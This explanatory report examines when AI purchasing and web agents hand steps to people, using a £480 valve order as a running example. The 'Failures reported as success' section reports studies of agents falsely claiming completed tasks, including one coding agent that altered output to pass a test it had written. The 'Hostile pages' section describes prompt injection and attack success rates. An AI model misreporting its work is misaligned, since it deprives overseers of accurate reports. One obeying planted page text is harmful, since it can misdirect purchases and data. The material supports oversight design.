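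Having a person check the work after a few steps looks sensible because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 90% chance of completing five steps without a mistake and an 82% chance of completing ten. If the person notices any mistakes at that point, they don't build up over the whole task. However, builders may count steps differently, so "ten steps" in the survey may not correspond to half of the £480 order.

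Firms also limit the harm a mistake can cause. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of steps in advance and left the agent to complete each one. One agent investigated faults and wrote reports, but engineers made any changes. Some agents worked in a test environment until their output had passed a set of checks, and others had only the access rights of the employee using them. About half of the surveyed systems served the firm's own staff, who can spot a bad answer before a customer sees it.

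The teams were better at controlling their agents than at measuring how well they worked. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in use. In insurance, a team might learn of a mistake only when a payment was lost or a patient's approval came late. A better model didn't always help. One team kept older models running because a new one could break a workflow the team had built around the old one's behavior.

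Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks and events for agent builders, and their survey covers many kinds of agents, not only web agents. Models have also improved a lot since then, and firms may now allow longer runs than they did in 2025. The survey is still useful because it shows how teams got agents into daily use, which was mostly by giving them less to do.

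### Failures reported as success

A success rate treats all failures as equal, so a firm should count the tasks an agent gives up on separately from those it gets wrong but reports as done. When an agent stops and says it can't find the cost centre, the finance officer loses a few minutes. If it orders the wrong valve and reports success, the firm has spent £480, the machine is still broken and nobody is looking for the problem.

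In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service tasks by eight families of models. He studied what he calls false success, where an agent claims to have completed something but the system's records show otherwise. Agents made a false claim in 45% of the failed runs for an airline and 47% of those for a shop. An agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund was on its way when the database held no refund.

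About 78% of the shop's runs succeeded, and roughly one run in ten ended with the agent falsely claiming success. A manager who read only the closing messages would have thought the agent much more reliable than it was.

In a third set of tasks, for a telephone company, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the result on their own device, which Advani thinks may explain the difference, though the tasks also differed in other ways. The worst result came from AppWorld, a test in which agents use personal apps such as shopping and payments. Agents had recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs where they recorded a verdict. Those runs used older models, such as GPT-4o, so the percentage is weak evidence about current ones.

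Newer systems also report success on tasks they have failed. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tests a system that divides computer tasks among several agents. The system failed at 125 tasks but reported success on 111 of them, or 89%. In the other 14, it gave up or ran out of budget. Just over half of the false reports began with a single agent's mistake at the screen, and another 30% with the way the system divided the task or combined the results. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) found that training can worsen the problem on web tasks with several parts, because trained agents often finished more confidently without having solved the whole task.

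Closing reports from coding agents are little better. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents declared a step complete and mentioned no shortcoming in 52% of the steps they had failed and 73% of the steps they had passed. If half of all steps had succeeded, a step with such a clean report would have about a 58% chance of being a success. Some agents had seen evidence of the failure and explained it away. One reversed the order of two items in an email command to satisfy a test it had written, which violated the written standard in its own files.

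Sometimes the agent can't tell from the website or tool that something has gone wrong. *SilentProbe* (2026) looks at tools that return an empty result instead of an error when they don't recognise a search term. Out of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agents tried another term in only 11 of those and never found the data, because they were guessing at synonyms for a label they had never seen. Most worded their answers cautiously, but in 41% of the silent failures the agent told the user that something didn't exist when it did, and in 12% it made up a figure. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by filtering for "motor valves" on a site that calls them "actuated valves", and then report that the part is out of stock.

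One way to catch false successes is to have a second language model read the record and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tried five models with several kinds of instruction, including one that gave the judge the full specification of the task. He scored them by how often a judge found a false success more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would give 50%. None scored above 65% on the customer-service runs. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages, and false successes end with such messages. A much simpler program that counts words and phrases scored 83% on tasks it had not seen, although it needed labelled examples from the same kinds of business.

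For the £480 order, checking the supplier's record against the original request is better than either alternative, because the result doesn't depend on how sure the agent sounds.

### Hostile pages

Some websites contain prompt injections, which are planted text that an agent can mistake for its user's instructions. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as text or images in the same conversation, and has to work out which instructions come from the user. The planted text may be in a product review or an advertisement, and may be invisible to people.

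Browser agents are especially exposed to attack because they read many pages that nobody has checked. Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences an agent can use everything it can do, such as opening web addresses, filling in forms and downloading files. A successful attack can change a purchase or plant text that stays in the agent's stored answers long after the visit.

Developers publish attack success rates, the share of attacks that work in tests. A rate means little without the number of attempts, the kind of software under attack and the safeguards in use. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a graphical screen with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded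 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

Repeated attacks succeed less often than compounding the single-attempt rate would suggest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier test by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured figure was 63%, so some situations must be much more resistant to repeated attacks than others.

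Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that adapts its methods and has 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. These rates are per attack, so they don't show whether the successes were spread across many environments or came from a few where nearly every attack could succeed.

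By July 2026 the published results were much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic said the model's resistance to injection had improved most over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports results for several companies' models from a Gray Swan test of prompt injection in general, not of browser use specifically. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of model can therefore change the risk about tenfold.

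Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. Real attacks are not random, because attackers can study a published defence and keep whatever works. Anthropic ran the browser test on its own software, and a firm that puts the same model behind a different controller may lose some of the protection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

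The risk to an order depends on how often the agent encounters an attack. An agent that only visits one established supplier may never see one, unless the site shows reviews or advertisements that outsiders can write. An agent that searches the open web for the cheapest valve will read pages written by all sorts of people, including some who know that the reader may be software that can spend money.

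## When should the agent stop and ask a person?

An agent that gets some orders wrong can avoid some of the losses by asking a person, but every question takes time. It should ask when the loss it expects to avoid is larger than the cost of asking. A firm can work this out from four numbers. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong if it carries on alone, q the chance that the person's answer is wrong, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of asking, which covers the person's time and the delay.

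If the agent carries on alone, the firm expects to lose pL. If the agent asks, the firm pays c and still expects to lose qL, because people make mistakes too. Asking is cheaper when c + qL is less than pL, which is the same as:

(p − q)L > c

Dividing by L turns this into a threshold: the agent should ask when p is greater than q + c/L.

Suppose the finance officer gives a wrong answer 2% of the time and each question takes five minutes, which costs the firm £4 at £48 an hour. For a £480 payment that the firm can't get back, c/L is 0.8%, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2.8%. For a form error that costs £10 to correct, c/L is 40%, so the agent should ask only if its chance of being wrong is above 42%. It should never ask about a mistake that costs less than about £4.08, because asking would cost more than the mistake even if the mistake were certain.

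L can be very different from the price. If the supplier takes back unused valves for a £30 fee and nobody is waiting for the part, the threshold for the same order is about 15%. If the wrong valve would idle a production line at a cost of £5,000, the threshold is about 2.1%, nearly all of which is the officer's own error rate.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler version of this rule, which assumes that the person is always right (q = 0). The agent should then hand over when its confidence is below 1 − c/L, which is 99.2% for the payment and 60% for the form. The assumption is reasonable for a question about the person's own preference, since the officer can hardly be wrong about which delivery date they want. It is less reasonable for a question about a cost centre, and can be badly wrong for a technical question.

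Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of picking the wrong valve, and the finance officer, who has never seen the machine, would pick the wrong one 30% of the time. Then p − q is negative, and asking the officer makes a wrong order more likely, however little time the question takes. The agent should ask a maintenance engineer instead.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem "learning to defer". A program learns both how to answer and when to pass a case to an expert. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the best policy is to defer when the program's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking, which is the rule above, and not just when the program is least certain. They also report that some common training methods based on the program's confidence can fail to find the best policy even with unlimited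 data.

The officer's 2% error rate may be too low to use as q, because q is the person's error rate on the questions the agent actually asks, and those are likely to be the hard ones. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, found something similar with two models. A small model started each computer task and handed the difficult ones to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. A monitor flagged 31 of the handed-over tasks as still looking difficult. When Opus did every task alone from the start, it completed 51.6% of the flagged tasks, compared with 74.5% of the handed-over tasks that weren't flagged. A person may also struggle with the questions that the agent finds hard. If q is 10% on those questions, the threshold for the £480 payment rises from 2.8% to 10.8%.

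Grouping questions lowers c. If the officer is already answering one question about the order, a second might cost only £0.50 of their time, so the agent should ask about the £10 form field when p is above 7% instead of 42%. Two of the 12 people in Mozannar and colleagues' study of Magentic-UI wanted their questions grouped.

### The three-part rule and the action guard

Designers of agents often use a simpler rule with three triggers. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), the agent hands over to a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the agent is over budget. Under *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for messages from agents to people, the agent calls a person when its confidence in the next action falls below a set level, when the action, such as transferring funds, has irreversible effects, or when the agent is stuck in a loop or has used up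 its allowed steps. The message has to give the reason, what has happened so far and what the person needs to do.

This rule is easy to program, but a single confidence level can't suit both a £10 error and a £480 one. If the firm sets the level at 90%, an agent with a 15% chance of making the £10 form error will ask, and the firm will spend £4 to avoid an expected loss of £1.30. At the same level, an agent with a 5% chance of getting the £480 order wrong will carry on, although asking would avoid an expected loss of £14.40. Only the irreversibility trigger catches that order. The rule also leaves out q, so it can send a question about valves to a finance officer.

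Asking a person before irreversible actions works even when the agent's confidence is no guide to whether it is right. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, does this with an "action guard". The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user to approve or refuse actions labelled "always", such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with those labelled "never", such as scrolling. For actions labelled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a separate language model with its own instructions decides whether the user needs to approve them.

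Nearly every important action in the £480 order is a click, including both "Add to basket" and "Pay £480", so the guard depends on a language model to tell them apart. The model can probably do this on a clearly labelled site, but it is harder when a button marked "Continue" also charges the card. A firm that often buys from the same supplier could avoid this problem by labelling that site's payment button as always irreversible.

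Whether an action can be undone is also an imperfect guide to the loss it could cause. An email to the supplier can't be unsent, but most of these emails would do no harm. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, six of the 12 participants thought that adding an item to a basket didn't need approval because the risk was low. The guard also gives no warning when the agent picks the wrong valve at step 4, because the agent can still change its choice. The officer gets no approval request until the payment, about 15 steps later.

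An approval also settles whether the firm has agreed to spend the money, which p and q don't measure. Even an agent that never made mistakes would need that agreement, within whatever payment limits the firm sets.

### Asking before the money is spent

An agent has to decide whether to ask a person and when. If it asks too early, it may waste a question whose answer it would have found on the next page, but the answer may be useless if it waits too long.

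Suppose that at step 4 the agent sees two versions of the valve and has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one, which would cost the firm £480. Never asking then costs £48 on average. Asking at once costs £4 plus a 2% chance of still losing £480, or £13.60 on average. But the product pages may list the machines that each version fits. If the agent can identify the right version from them four times out of five, it needs to ask only one time in five, and the average cost of looking first is £2.72. Asking after an irreversible payment costs £52 on average, because the firm pays £4 for the question and still has the expected loss of £48.

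Deciding when to ask is an optimal stopping problem. At each step the agent can stop and ask, or it can continue, which may give it more information but also takes it closer to an action it can't undo. Lin and colleagues point out that help is most useful before the agent commits to an action, so an estimate of uncertainty has to be early as well as accurate.

One way to measure the value of stepping in is to take the expected result with the intervention and subtract the expected result without it. Two runs can have the same chance of failure but very different values on this measure. For example, it's easy to recover from opening the wrong file, but not from sending an email to the wrong person. An agent that has just pressed "Pay" may have a 50% chance of being wrong, yet gain nothing by asking a person at that point.

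Wang and colleagues tested the effect of timing separately from the choice of tasks. On the tasks that their small model most often handed to Opus, they compared handovers at the moments the small model chose with handovers at shuffled moments. The small model's timing gave a success rate of 64.6% at $0.67 per task, compared with 60.4% at $0.79 for the shuffled timing. The gain was modest, but Opus is always available. Timing may matter more when the helper is a person who may be busy.

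Mozannar and colleagues instructed Magentic-UI to do its best with its other components before asking the user for help, because they wanted as few interruptions as possible. They acknowledge that they had no data on when to interrupt and chose the wording of the instruction by trying the system out. Their policy suits tasks where a failed attempt does no harm, but on a checkout page a failed attempt may result in an unwanted purchase. Five of their 12 participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague.

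For the £480 order, the agent should clear up a vague request before it opens the supplier's site. If a doubt comes up later, it should check the pages that might settle it, then ask before paying.

### A question or a takeover

The agent should ask for an answer when it lacks information and for a takeover when it lacks an ability. If it doesn't know the cost centre, the reply "4410" is enough. If it can't operate the site's date picker, telling it the date again won't help, so the officer has to take over the browser. A useful test is whether a perfect answer would let the agent finish the step. If it has already received a correct answer and still fails, it should ask for a takeover instead of repeating the question.

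The agent should look up missing information that is already on record, such as the cost centre on the last invoice for the same machine. It should ask for information that only a person has, such as whether this repair is urgent enough to justify £25 for next-day delivery. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction between ignorance and ambiguity. The agent can't find out what the user meant by searching, and asking users for facts they may not know wastes their time.

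One method they describe chooses the question whose answer should most reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's intention. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose four versions of the valve are equally likely, which is two bits of uncertainty. If two of them are motorised, the answer to "Manual or motorised?" leaves two versions and removes one bit. The machine's model number might leave only one version, which would remove both bits. But if the officer can find that number only half the time, asking for it also removes one bit on average, so the agent might as well ask the easier question.

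The thing the agent is least sure of may not be the best thing to ask about. If every courier would deliver in time, the agent doesn't need to ask which one the firm prefers, even if it has no idea.

### How the agent estimates its chance of error

To use the asking rule, the agent has to estimate p, the chance that the order is wrong, including the choice of valve at step 4. Just before the payment, the agent may estimate a 99.9% chance that it is about to press the right button, but that estimate doesn't cover mistakes made in earlier steps.

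Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step doesn't reliably give the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which both steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that gives each a 50% chance is perfectly accurate about the steps, and the product is 25%. But if both steps need heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. In their tests on chains of four questions, stated confidence was off by an average of 16 to 20 percentage points for each question, while the product was off by 36 to 53 points for the whole chain.

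The easiest way to estimate p is to have the model state its confidence as it works. Lin and colleagues tested this on 300 questions that the agent answered by searching for articles. At each step, the model estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall average, so the model looked better calibrated than it was.

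The researchers repeated the test in August 2026 with a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered more of the questions correctly (71.7% against 65.7%) but was overconfident at every step. The gap was 24.5 points early in a run and 60.8 points late in one, although the late figure comes from only 13 measurements. Overconfidence late in a run is a serious problem for purchases, because payment comes near the end. The 2.8% threshold is also unusable with stated confidence alone, because the errors in that confidence are many times larger than the threshold.

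A firm can try to correct the agent's stated confidence using past results. If the agent was right on only 80% of the orders where it claimed to be 95% sure, the controller can treat 95% as 80%. In Lin and colleagues' test on the older model, this kind of correction removed most of the average error but left the overconfidence late in a run almost unchanged.

Another method is to have the model make the same decision several times and count how often the results agree. If it picks one valve seven times out of ten and the other three times, a rough estimate of p for the more frequent choice is 30%. Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. It can also be hard to tell whether two actions agree, because searching for a part and browsing to it take different clicks but lead to the same page. And if the model misunderstands the request in the same way every time, its answers will all agree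 but still be wrong.

Some systems look for unfamiliar screens. GEM, mentioned in *VeriOS* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), calls a person when a screen differs too much from known data. In a related method, Wang and colleagues record the small model's internal activity during past tasks, then check whether its current activity is closer to that of past failures or successes. This method requires access to this activity, which a firm usually doesn't have when it pays to use a model over the internet.

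The results were only somewhat better than guessing. Before a task began, the method gave failures a higher risk score than successes 75% of the time for one small model and 60% for another, where guessing would give 50%. During the task, the figures were 61% and 58%. Even a weak score can help a system choose which tasks to hand over. Across four small models, the full system completed 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more tasks than a system that handed over tasks at random at about the same rate, though part of the gain came from monitoring Opus after the handover. The method can miss a mistake in the £480 order, because a familiar results page can still contain the wrong valve.

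Run time is easy to measure and can signal failure. Mozannar and colleagues' failed runs took about twice as long as their successful ones. In Lin and colleagues' test of the older model, 77% of the runs that finished in three steps succeeded, but only 13% of the 15 runs that reached the six-step limit did. The signal is weaker while a run is still going. Magentic-UI's timing data covers 464 successful runs and 99 failed ones. When half of the successful runs had finished, the other 232 were still going, so failures made up at most 30% of the remaining runs. A slow run is a good reason for the controller to check for a loop, but it doesn't give a precise value for p.

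### Agents trained to ask

Developers can also train an agent to recognise when it needs help. *OS-Kairos* (2025) describes an agent that learns to produce a confidence score with every action. When the score is below a threshold, the system asks a person for help. At the lowest threshold the agent works alone, and at the highest it involves a person at every step.

If the scores were accurate, the asking rule would set this threshold at about 97% for the £480 payment and 58% for the £10 form error. A firm would therefore need to vary the threshold with the action.

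Wu and colleagues object that this kind of system interrupts the task without explaining why. Their agent, VeriOS-Agent, asks the person a specific question, then uses the answer and continues operating the screen itself.

To train and test it, they collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktop computers and websites. About 60% show a situation in which the agent should check with someone, because the instruction lacks information, there are several plausible choices, something has gone wrong with the device, or the action is sensitive, such as sharing the user's location. The other screenshots are normal. Existing models sorted the screenshots into these five categories correctly only 46.5% to 61.0% of the time.

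The model trains on each screenshot twice. It first learns to use the instruction and the screenshot to identify the situation and write a suitable question. It then learns to choose the next action, with the question and a person's answer added to the input. A final stage of training rewards it equally for handling the situation and for choosing the action. The resulting model identified 80.2% of situations correctly.

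The table shows how often the larger version of VeriOS-Agent took the correct next step, compared with the strongest of the other models.

| Situation | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | VeriOS-Agent-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Several plausible choices | 16.7% | 47.6% |
| Missing information | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Something wrong with the device | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 77.8% | 94.1% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 70.1% |

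The published totals of 54.0% and 73.8% exaggerate the difference between the two models because they were calculated differently. VeriOS-Agent's 73.8% is a plain average of the five rows, while the other model's 54.0% gives every screenshot equal weight. With equal weighting, VeriOS-Agent would score about 70%. The percentages also imply that the test set had 187 screenshots, of which only 14 had missing information. Training clearly helped, but the size of the gain on those 14 is very uncertain.

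Choosing between two valves whose codes differ by one letter is a case with several plausible choices, and VeriOS-Agent took the correct step in fewer than half of such cases. The test also covers only one screen at a time, so it doesn't measure how many unnecessary questions the agent would ask during a 20-step order.

Even correct answers can make an agent perform worse. When Wu and colleagues gave correct question-and-answer pairs to models without this training, a small model's success rate on normal screens fell from 37.8% to 30.5%, while the largest model's fell by only about one percentage point.

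### When the agent is wrong but confident

Most of these estimates fail when the agent is wrong and shows no sign of doubt. Magentic-UI asked for help much less often than it needed to. It completed 30.3% of a set of research tasks alone, but when Mozannar and colleagues gave it a simulated user with extra information about each task, it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks and left the final answer to the user in 18%. It used GPT-4o, now an old model, and its instructions made asking a last resort, so a newer agent may ask more readily.

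Better estimates of p won't necessarily fix this. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which robots carried on despite uncertainty about what they saw or could do. They point out that a model can produce a useful warning that the rest of the system doesn't act on. One remedy they describe is to block whole classes of irreversible action in advance, based on their risk, so that safety doesn't depend on a precise estimate at each step.

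*Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost rises the further the agent's confidence is from its true accuracy, in either direction. Suppose a firm places 100 orders like the £480 one, and the agent gets 10 wrong while always claiming to be 99% sure. Under the rule, the agent asks only when its confidence is below about 97%, so it never asks, and the firm loses £4,800. If the officer has to approve every order, the firm spends £400 on approvals and loses £960 on the two orders that the officer gets wrong, or £1,360 in total.

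Now suppose the firm has a warning signal that flags 20 of the orders, including five of the 10 bad ones, and the agent asks only about those 20. The table compares the total cost of the three policies for different values of L.

| Loss per error | Never ask | Ask about the 20 flagged orders | Ask about every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £100 | £134 | £420 |
| £50 | £500 | £350 | £500 |
| £480 | £4,800 | £2,672 | £1,360 |

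With these numbers, using the signal is cheapest only when an error costs between about £17 and £94. For smaller losses the firm should let the agent carry on, and for larger ones it should require approval every time, because the five bad orders that the signal misses would cost more than the extra approvals. This supports a system with three classes like the action guard's, as long as the firm sorts actions by how much an error would cost. The calculation assumes that the officer catches nearly every bad order, which may be optimistic for someone who approves orders all day.

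The firm can find out how often the agent is confidently wrong by having someone check a random sample of the orders the agent didn't ask about. To be 95% confident that the error rate on £480 orders is below 2.8%, the firm would need about 105 checked orders in a row without a mistake. At ten checks a week, that takes more than two months. The firm should start again if it changes the model or the supplier redesigns its checkout.

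## What happens when a step is handed to a person?

When an agent hands a step to a person, the controller saves the state of the task, chooses whom to ask, sends a request and waits. When the reply arrives, it checks that the page hasn't changed, then resumes the task.

Suppose the agent has filled in the whole £480 order and needs the finance officer's approval before it presses "Pay".

### Saving the order and choosing the person

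The controller should save the original request, the firm's order number, the product code, the quantity, the total, the delivery date and a list of what the agent has done. It should keep this record outside the browser so the order isn't lost if the session expires. A screenshot is useful to the officer, but the controller also needs the values as text so it can compare them with the page later.

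Saving an order doesn't extend the permission to place it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, distinguishes between a record that lets software resume a task and lasting authority to carry it out. The record of the £480 order may still be accurate on Friday, but the officer's approval on Monday may have been for that day's budget. The record should therefore include when the permission ends.

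Whom the agent should ask depends on what it needs. The finance officer can approve the spending, but a maintenance engineer is better placed to answer a question about the valve. Zhu and Cai also distinguish whoever grants the authority from the operator who approves actions on their behalf. A firm should give the controller a list of who may approve what, up to what amount, and who covers for each approver. The agent should never take a contact from the supplier's page, because a prompt injection could send the request to an attacker.

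### What the request must contain

The officer may know nothing about the order until the request arrives, so the request has to make sense by itself. For the £480 order, it should contain:

- the task: a replacement valve for the packing machine, which maintenance asked for this morning
- what the agent has done: it has put one valve in the basket, with the full product code shown, and completed the delivery page, but has paid nothing
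- the exact choice: pay this supplier £480 with the firm's card, or don't
- what follows from each option: if the officer approves, the agent pays at once, and returning the valve would cost £30; if the officer refuses, the agent leaves the basket unpaid and tells maintenance
- the deadline: 3 pm, after which the agent will not pay and the valve will not arrive tomorrow

"Shall I continue?" is a poor request because the officer can't tell whether it covers the next page or the payment. Each request also needs its own number, so that if the officer has two requests waiting and replies "yes" by email, the controller can match the reply to the right one.

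### Waiting, and what to do if nobody replies

Several time limits may apply while the agent waits for a person to reply. The supplier's site may end the session after 20 minutes without activity, the price may hold only until midnight, and the last van may leave at 4 pm. The deadline for the person's reply should leave the agent enough time to finish before the van leaves. It can fall after the session ends if the controller can sign in again and rebuild the basket.

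The controller also needs a plan for when the person is in a meeting or on holiday. It could send a reminder after half the time has passed and then ask the deputy. Once it has asked two people, it should accept only one answer to the request. Otherwise the deputy might approve the payment at 2.30 and the officer at 2.45, and the firm might buy two valves.

If neither replies, the agent should do whatever leaves the firm's position unchanged. For the £480 order, that means not paying, keeping the record and telling maintenance that the order is still waiting. The agent should never treat silence as approval of a payment, because an officer who was too busy to reply might have refused it.

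Sometimes, though, doing nothing causes harm. If the missing valve would idle a production line at a cost of £5,000, the firm needs a third person to contact, or an approval given in advance for urgent parts. Waiting also commits the firm to spending money when a free trial turns into a paid subscription at midnight. For minor choices, such as which of two acceptable delivery slots to book, the agent can take the cheaper one. The firm should settle these defaults before the agent starts, when people have time to think about them.

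### Checking the page before resuming

An approval covers what the person saw, so the controller should reload the page and compare it with the saved record before doing anything else.

| What the controller finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The session has expired | Sign in, rebuild the basket, and pay only if the supplier, part, quantity, delivery and total all match |
| The total has risen to £495 | Ask again, unless the officer approved a limit that covers it |
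| The part is out of stock | Close the request and make a new plan, because the approval was for that part |
| The order already appears in the supplier's history | Stop, because someone may have placed it by phone |
| The reply came after the deadline | Don't pay, and send a new request if the firm still needs the part |

A lower total is also worth checking. If the total has dropped from £480 to £390, the supplier may be running a sale, or the agent may have rebuilt the basket with the other version of the valve.

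Late replies are easy to mishandle because they look like ordinary ones. An officer who approves at 4.45 pm may not notice that the request expired at 3 pm and will assume the valve is on its way. The controller should tell the officer at once that the agent has not placed the order.

After a takeover, the agent needs to observe everything again, because the person may have changed the quantity, opened another page or finished the order. The controller should also block the agent's actions during the takeover, so that the agent and the person don't edit the same form at once. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. An officer who receives a half-completed checkout with two minutes left on the session may be unable to do anything useful after pressing the button.

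When the checks pass, the agent carries out only the approved action. It then looks for the order in the supplier's records and tells the officer the result.

### Consulting a person or transferring the case

Customer-service software offers two kinds of handover. In a consultation, a person advises the agent privately and the agent continues the conversation. In a transfer, a person takes over the whole case.

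ASAPP's *HILA workflow* describes a product whose agent can ask a member of staff for guidance, an approval or a decision on company policy. The member of staff sees the conversation so far and replies to the agent, so the customer isn't transferred. The company using the product can also set it to transfer the case, with its full history, when the work needs research, several steps or another application.

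That division also suits purchasing. Asking the finance officer for the code "4410" is a consultation, and replying takes the officer about ten seconds. If the supplier has stopped making the valve and someone must find an alternative, asking a series of short questions could take longer than giving the job to a maintenance engineer.

Transferring a case without its history wastes the agent's work. In *Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, Kraus, Oshrat and colleagues expect customers to be less patient by the time they reach a person, partly because they have to start again. These researchers want operators to use information the system has already collected. An engineer who receives only "order failed" also has to start again, and may spend the full 15 minutes the order would have taken without an agent.

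### How many people does it take?

A virtual agent that answers half of all questions reduces human operators' work by less than half, because it usually answers the easier ones. In *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues (2022) calculated how much a virtual agent helps one operator. Their group at Bar-Ilan University in Israel studied a help desk for people doing a long task step by step, such as setting up home Wi-Fi. Every question goes first to a virtual agent, and a human operator answers the ones it can't.

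Let β be the share of questions left to the operator, and s_β the average time they take. Let s be the average time for all questions when the operator answers every one. The theorem states that the number of clients can grow by a factor c, without a longer average wait, as long as:

c ≤ s/(βs_β)

Here c is a growth factor, not the cost of asking from the previous section.

Suppose easy questions take the operator one minute and hard ones take five, and the agent answers all the easy ones. If half the questions are hard, an operator working alone needs 300 minutes to answer 100 questions. With the agent, the operator spends 250 minutes on the 50 hard ones, and can therefore serve 300/250 = 1.2 times as many clients. If only a fifth of the questions are hard, the operator's time falls from 180 minutes to 100, and the operator can serve 1.8 times as many clients.

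The proof uses a standard model of a queue with one server, in which questions arrive at random and can take any length of time to answer. The average wait before the operator starts on a question is:

W = λ(s² + σ²) / (2(1 − ρ))

where λ is the number of questions arriving per minute, σ is the standard deviation of the answering time, and ρ = λs is the share of time the operator is busy. When the number of clients grows by the full factor c, the operator is exactly as busy as before. The questions that the agent answers have no wait, so the average over all questions falls. The proof also assumes that the operator's answering times vary less once the easy questions are gone.

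The agent can reduce the average wait while making people who need the operator wait longer. Suppose the operator is busy 60% of the time and half of the questions are hard. Without the agent, everyone waits 3.25 minutes on average. With the agent and 20% more clients, the overall average falls to about 1.9 minutes, but people with hard questions wait 3.75 minutes because they now queue only behind other five-minute questions. The number of clients could grow by only about 13%, rather than 20%, without lengthening the wait for hard questions. If a fifth of the questions are hard, it could grow by about 47% rather than 80%.

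For a purchasing firm, the wait for hard questions is the one that matters, because those are the only ones that reach the finance officer while a checkout session runs down. If each handover takes five minutes and the officer does nothing else, the formula gives these waits:

| Handovers per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2.5 minutes |
| 9.6 | 80% | 10 minutes |
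| 10.8 | 90% | 22.5 minutes |

When the officer is busy 80% of the time, the average request gets attention before a 20-minute session expires. About one more handover an hour pushes the average wait past 20 minutes. A firm that plans for its officer to be fully occupied will therefore have many expired sessions.

### What the simulations found

Oshrat and colleagues also simulated the help desk, with each client asking about one question every ten minutes. They counted how many clients one operator could serve while keeping the expected wait for a hard question under five minutes. When hard questions took about five minutes, the operator could serve 4 clients with no agent, 6 if the agent answered half the questions, and 11 if it answered 80%.

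These gains look larger than the 1.2 and 1.8 above, but they measure something else. When the simulation has no agent, every question apparently takes the operator about five minutes, so none are quick. The simulation also limits the wait for hard questions rather than the average wait. In a separate comparison closer to the theorem, agents that answered 20%, 50% and 70% of the questions allowed growth by factors of 1, about 1.3 and about 2. The formula gives 1.1, 1.3 and 1.8 for the same settings, which is reasonably close.

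Making the operator faster helped almost as much as improving the agent. With an agent that answered half of the questions, cutting the operator's time on a hard question from five minutes to three raised the number of clients one operator could serve from 6 to 10. Improving the agent so that it answered 80% of the questions raised the number from 6 to 11. With both changes, one operator could serve 20 clients, compared with 6 for an operator who answered at the faster speed without an agent. This is a good reason to write requests for help carefully, since a clear request saves time on every handover.

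Adding a second operator, while keeping the number of clients per operator the same, shortened the wait slightly because one could help when the other was busy. Adding more operators made almost no further difference. A small firm probably gets most of the benefit from a second operator, who can also cover holidays.

The group also tested the idea with 20 people playing a computer-building game. In one condition an operator working alone served 11 clients, and in the other an operator with virtual agents served 18. Only one client in each session was a real participant, and the others were placeholders that took up the operator's time. The wait for the operator was about the same, at 63 and 62 seconds, but the average time to an answer fell from 91 seconds to 51. Participants also rated the wait and the information more highly with the agent, but the improvement in their rating of the service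 was not statistically significant. The study was small, and a mistake in a game does less harm than a firm buying the wrong valve.

### When the agent doesn't know what it can't answer

The model assumes that the agent can quickly recognise a question it can't answer. In the experiments, the agent relied on clients for much of this. It rephrased each question and asked the client whether it had understood correctly, then asked whether the answer had helped. After one failed attempt, it passed the question to the operator. A supplier's website doesn't give the agent this feedback, and agents often report success on tasks they have failed.

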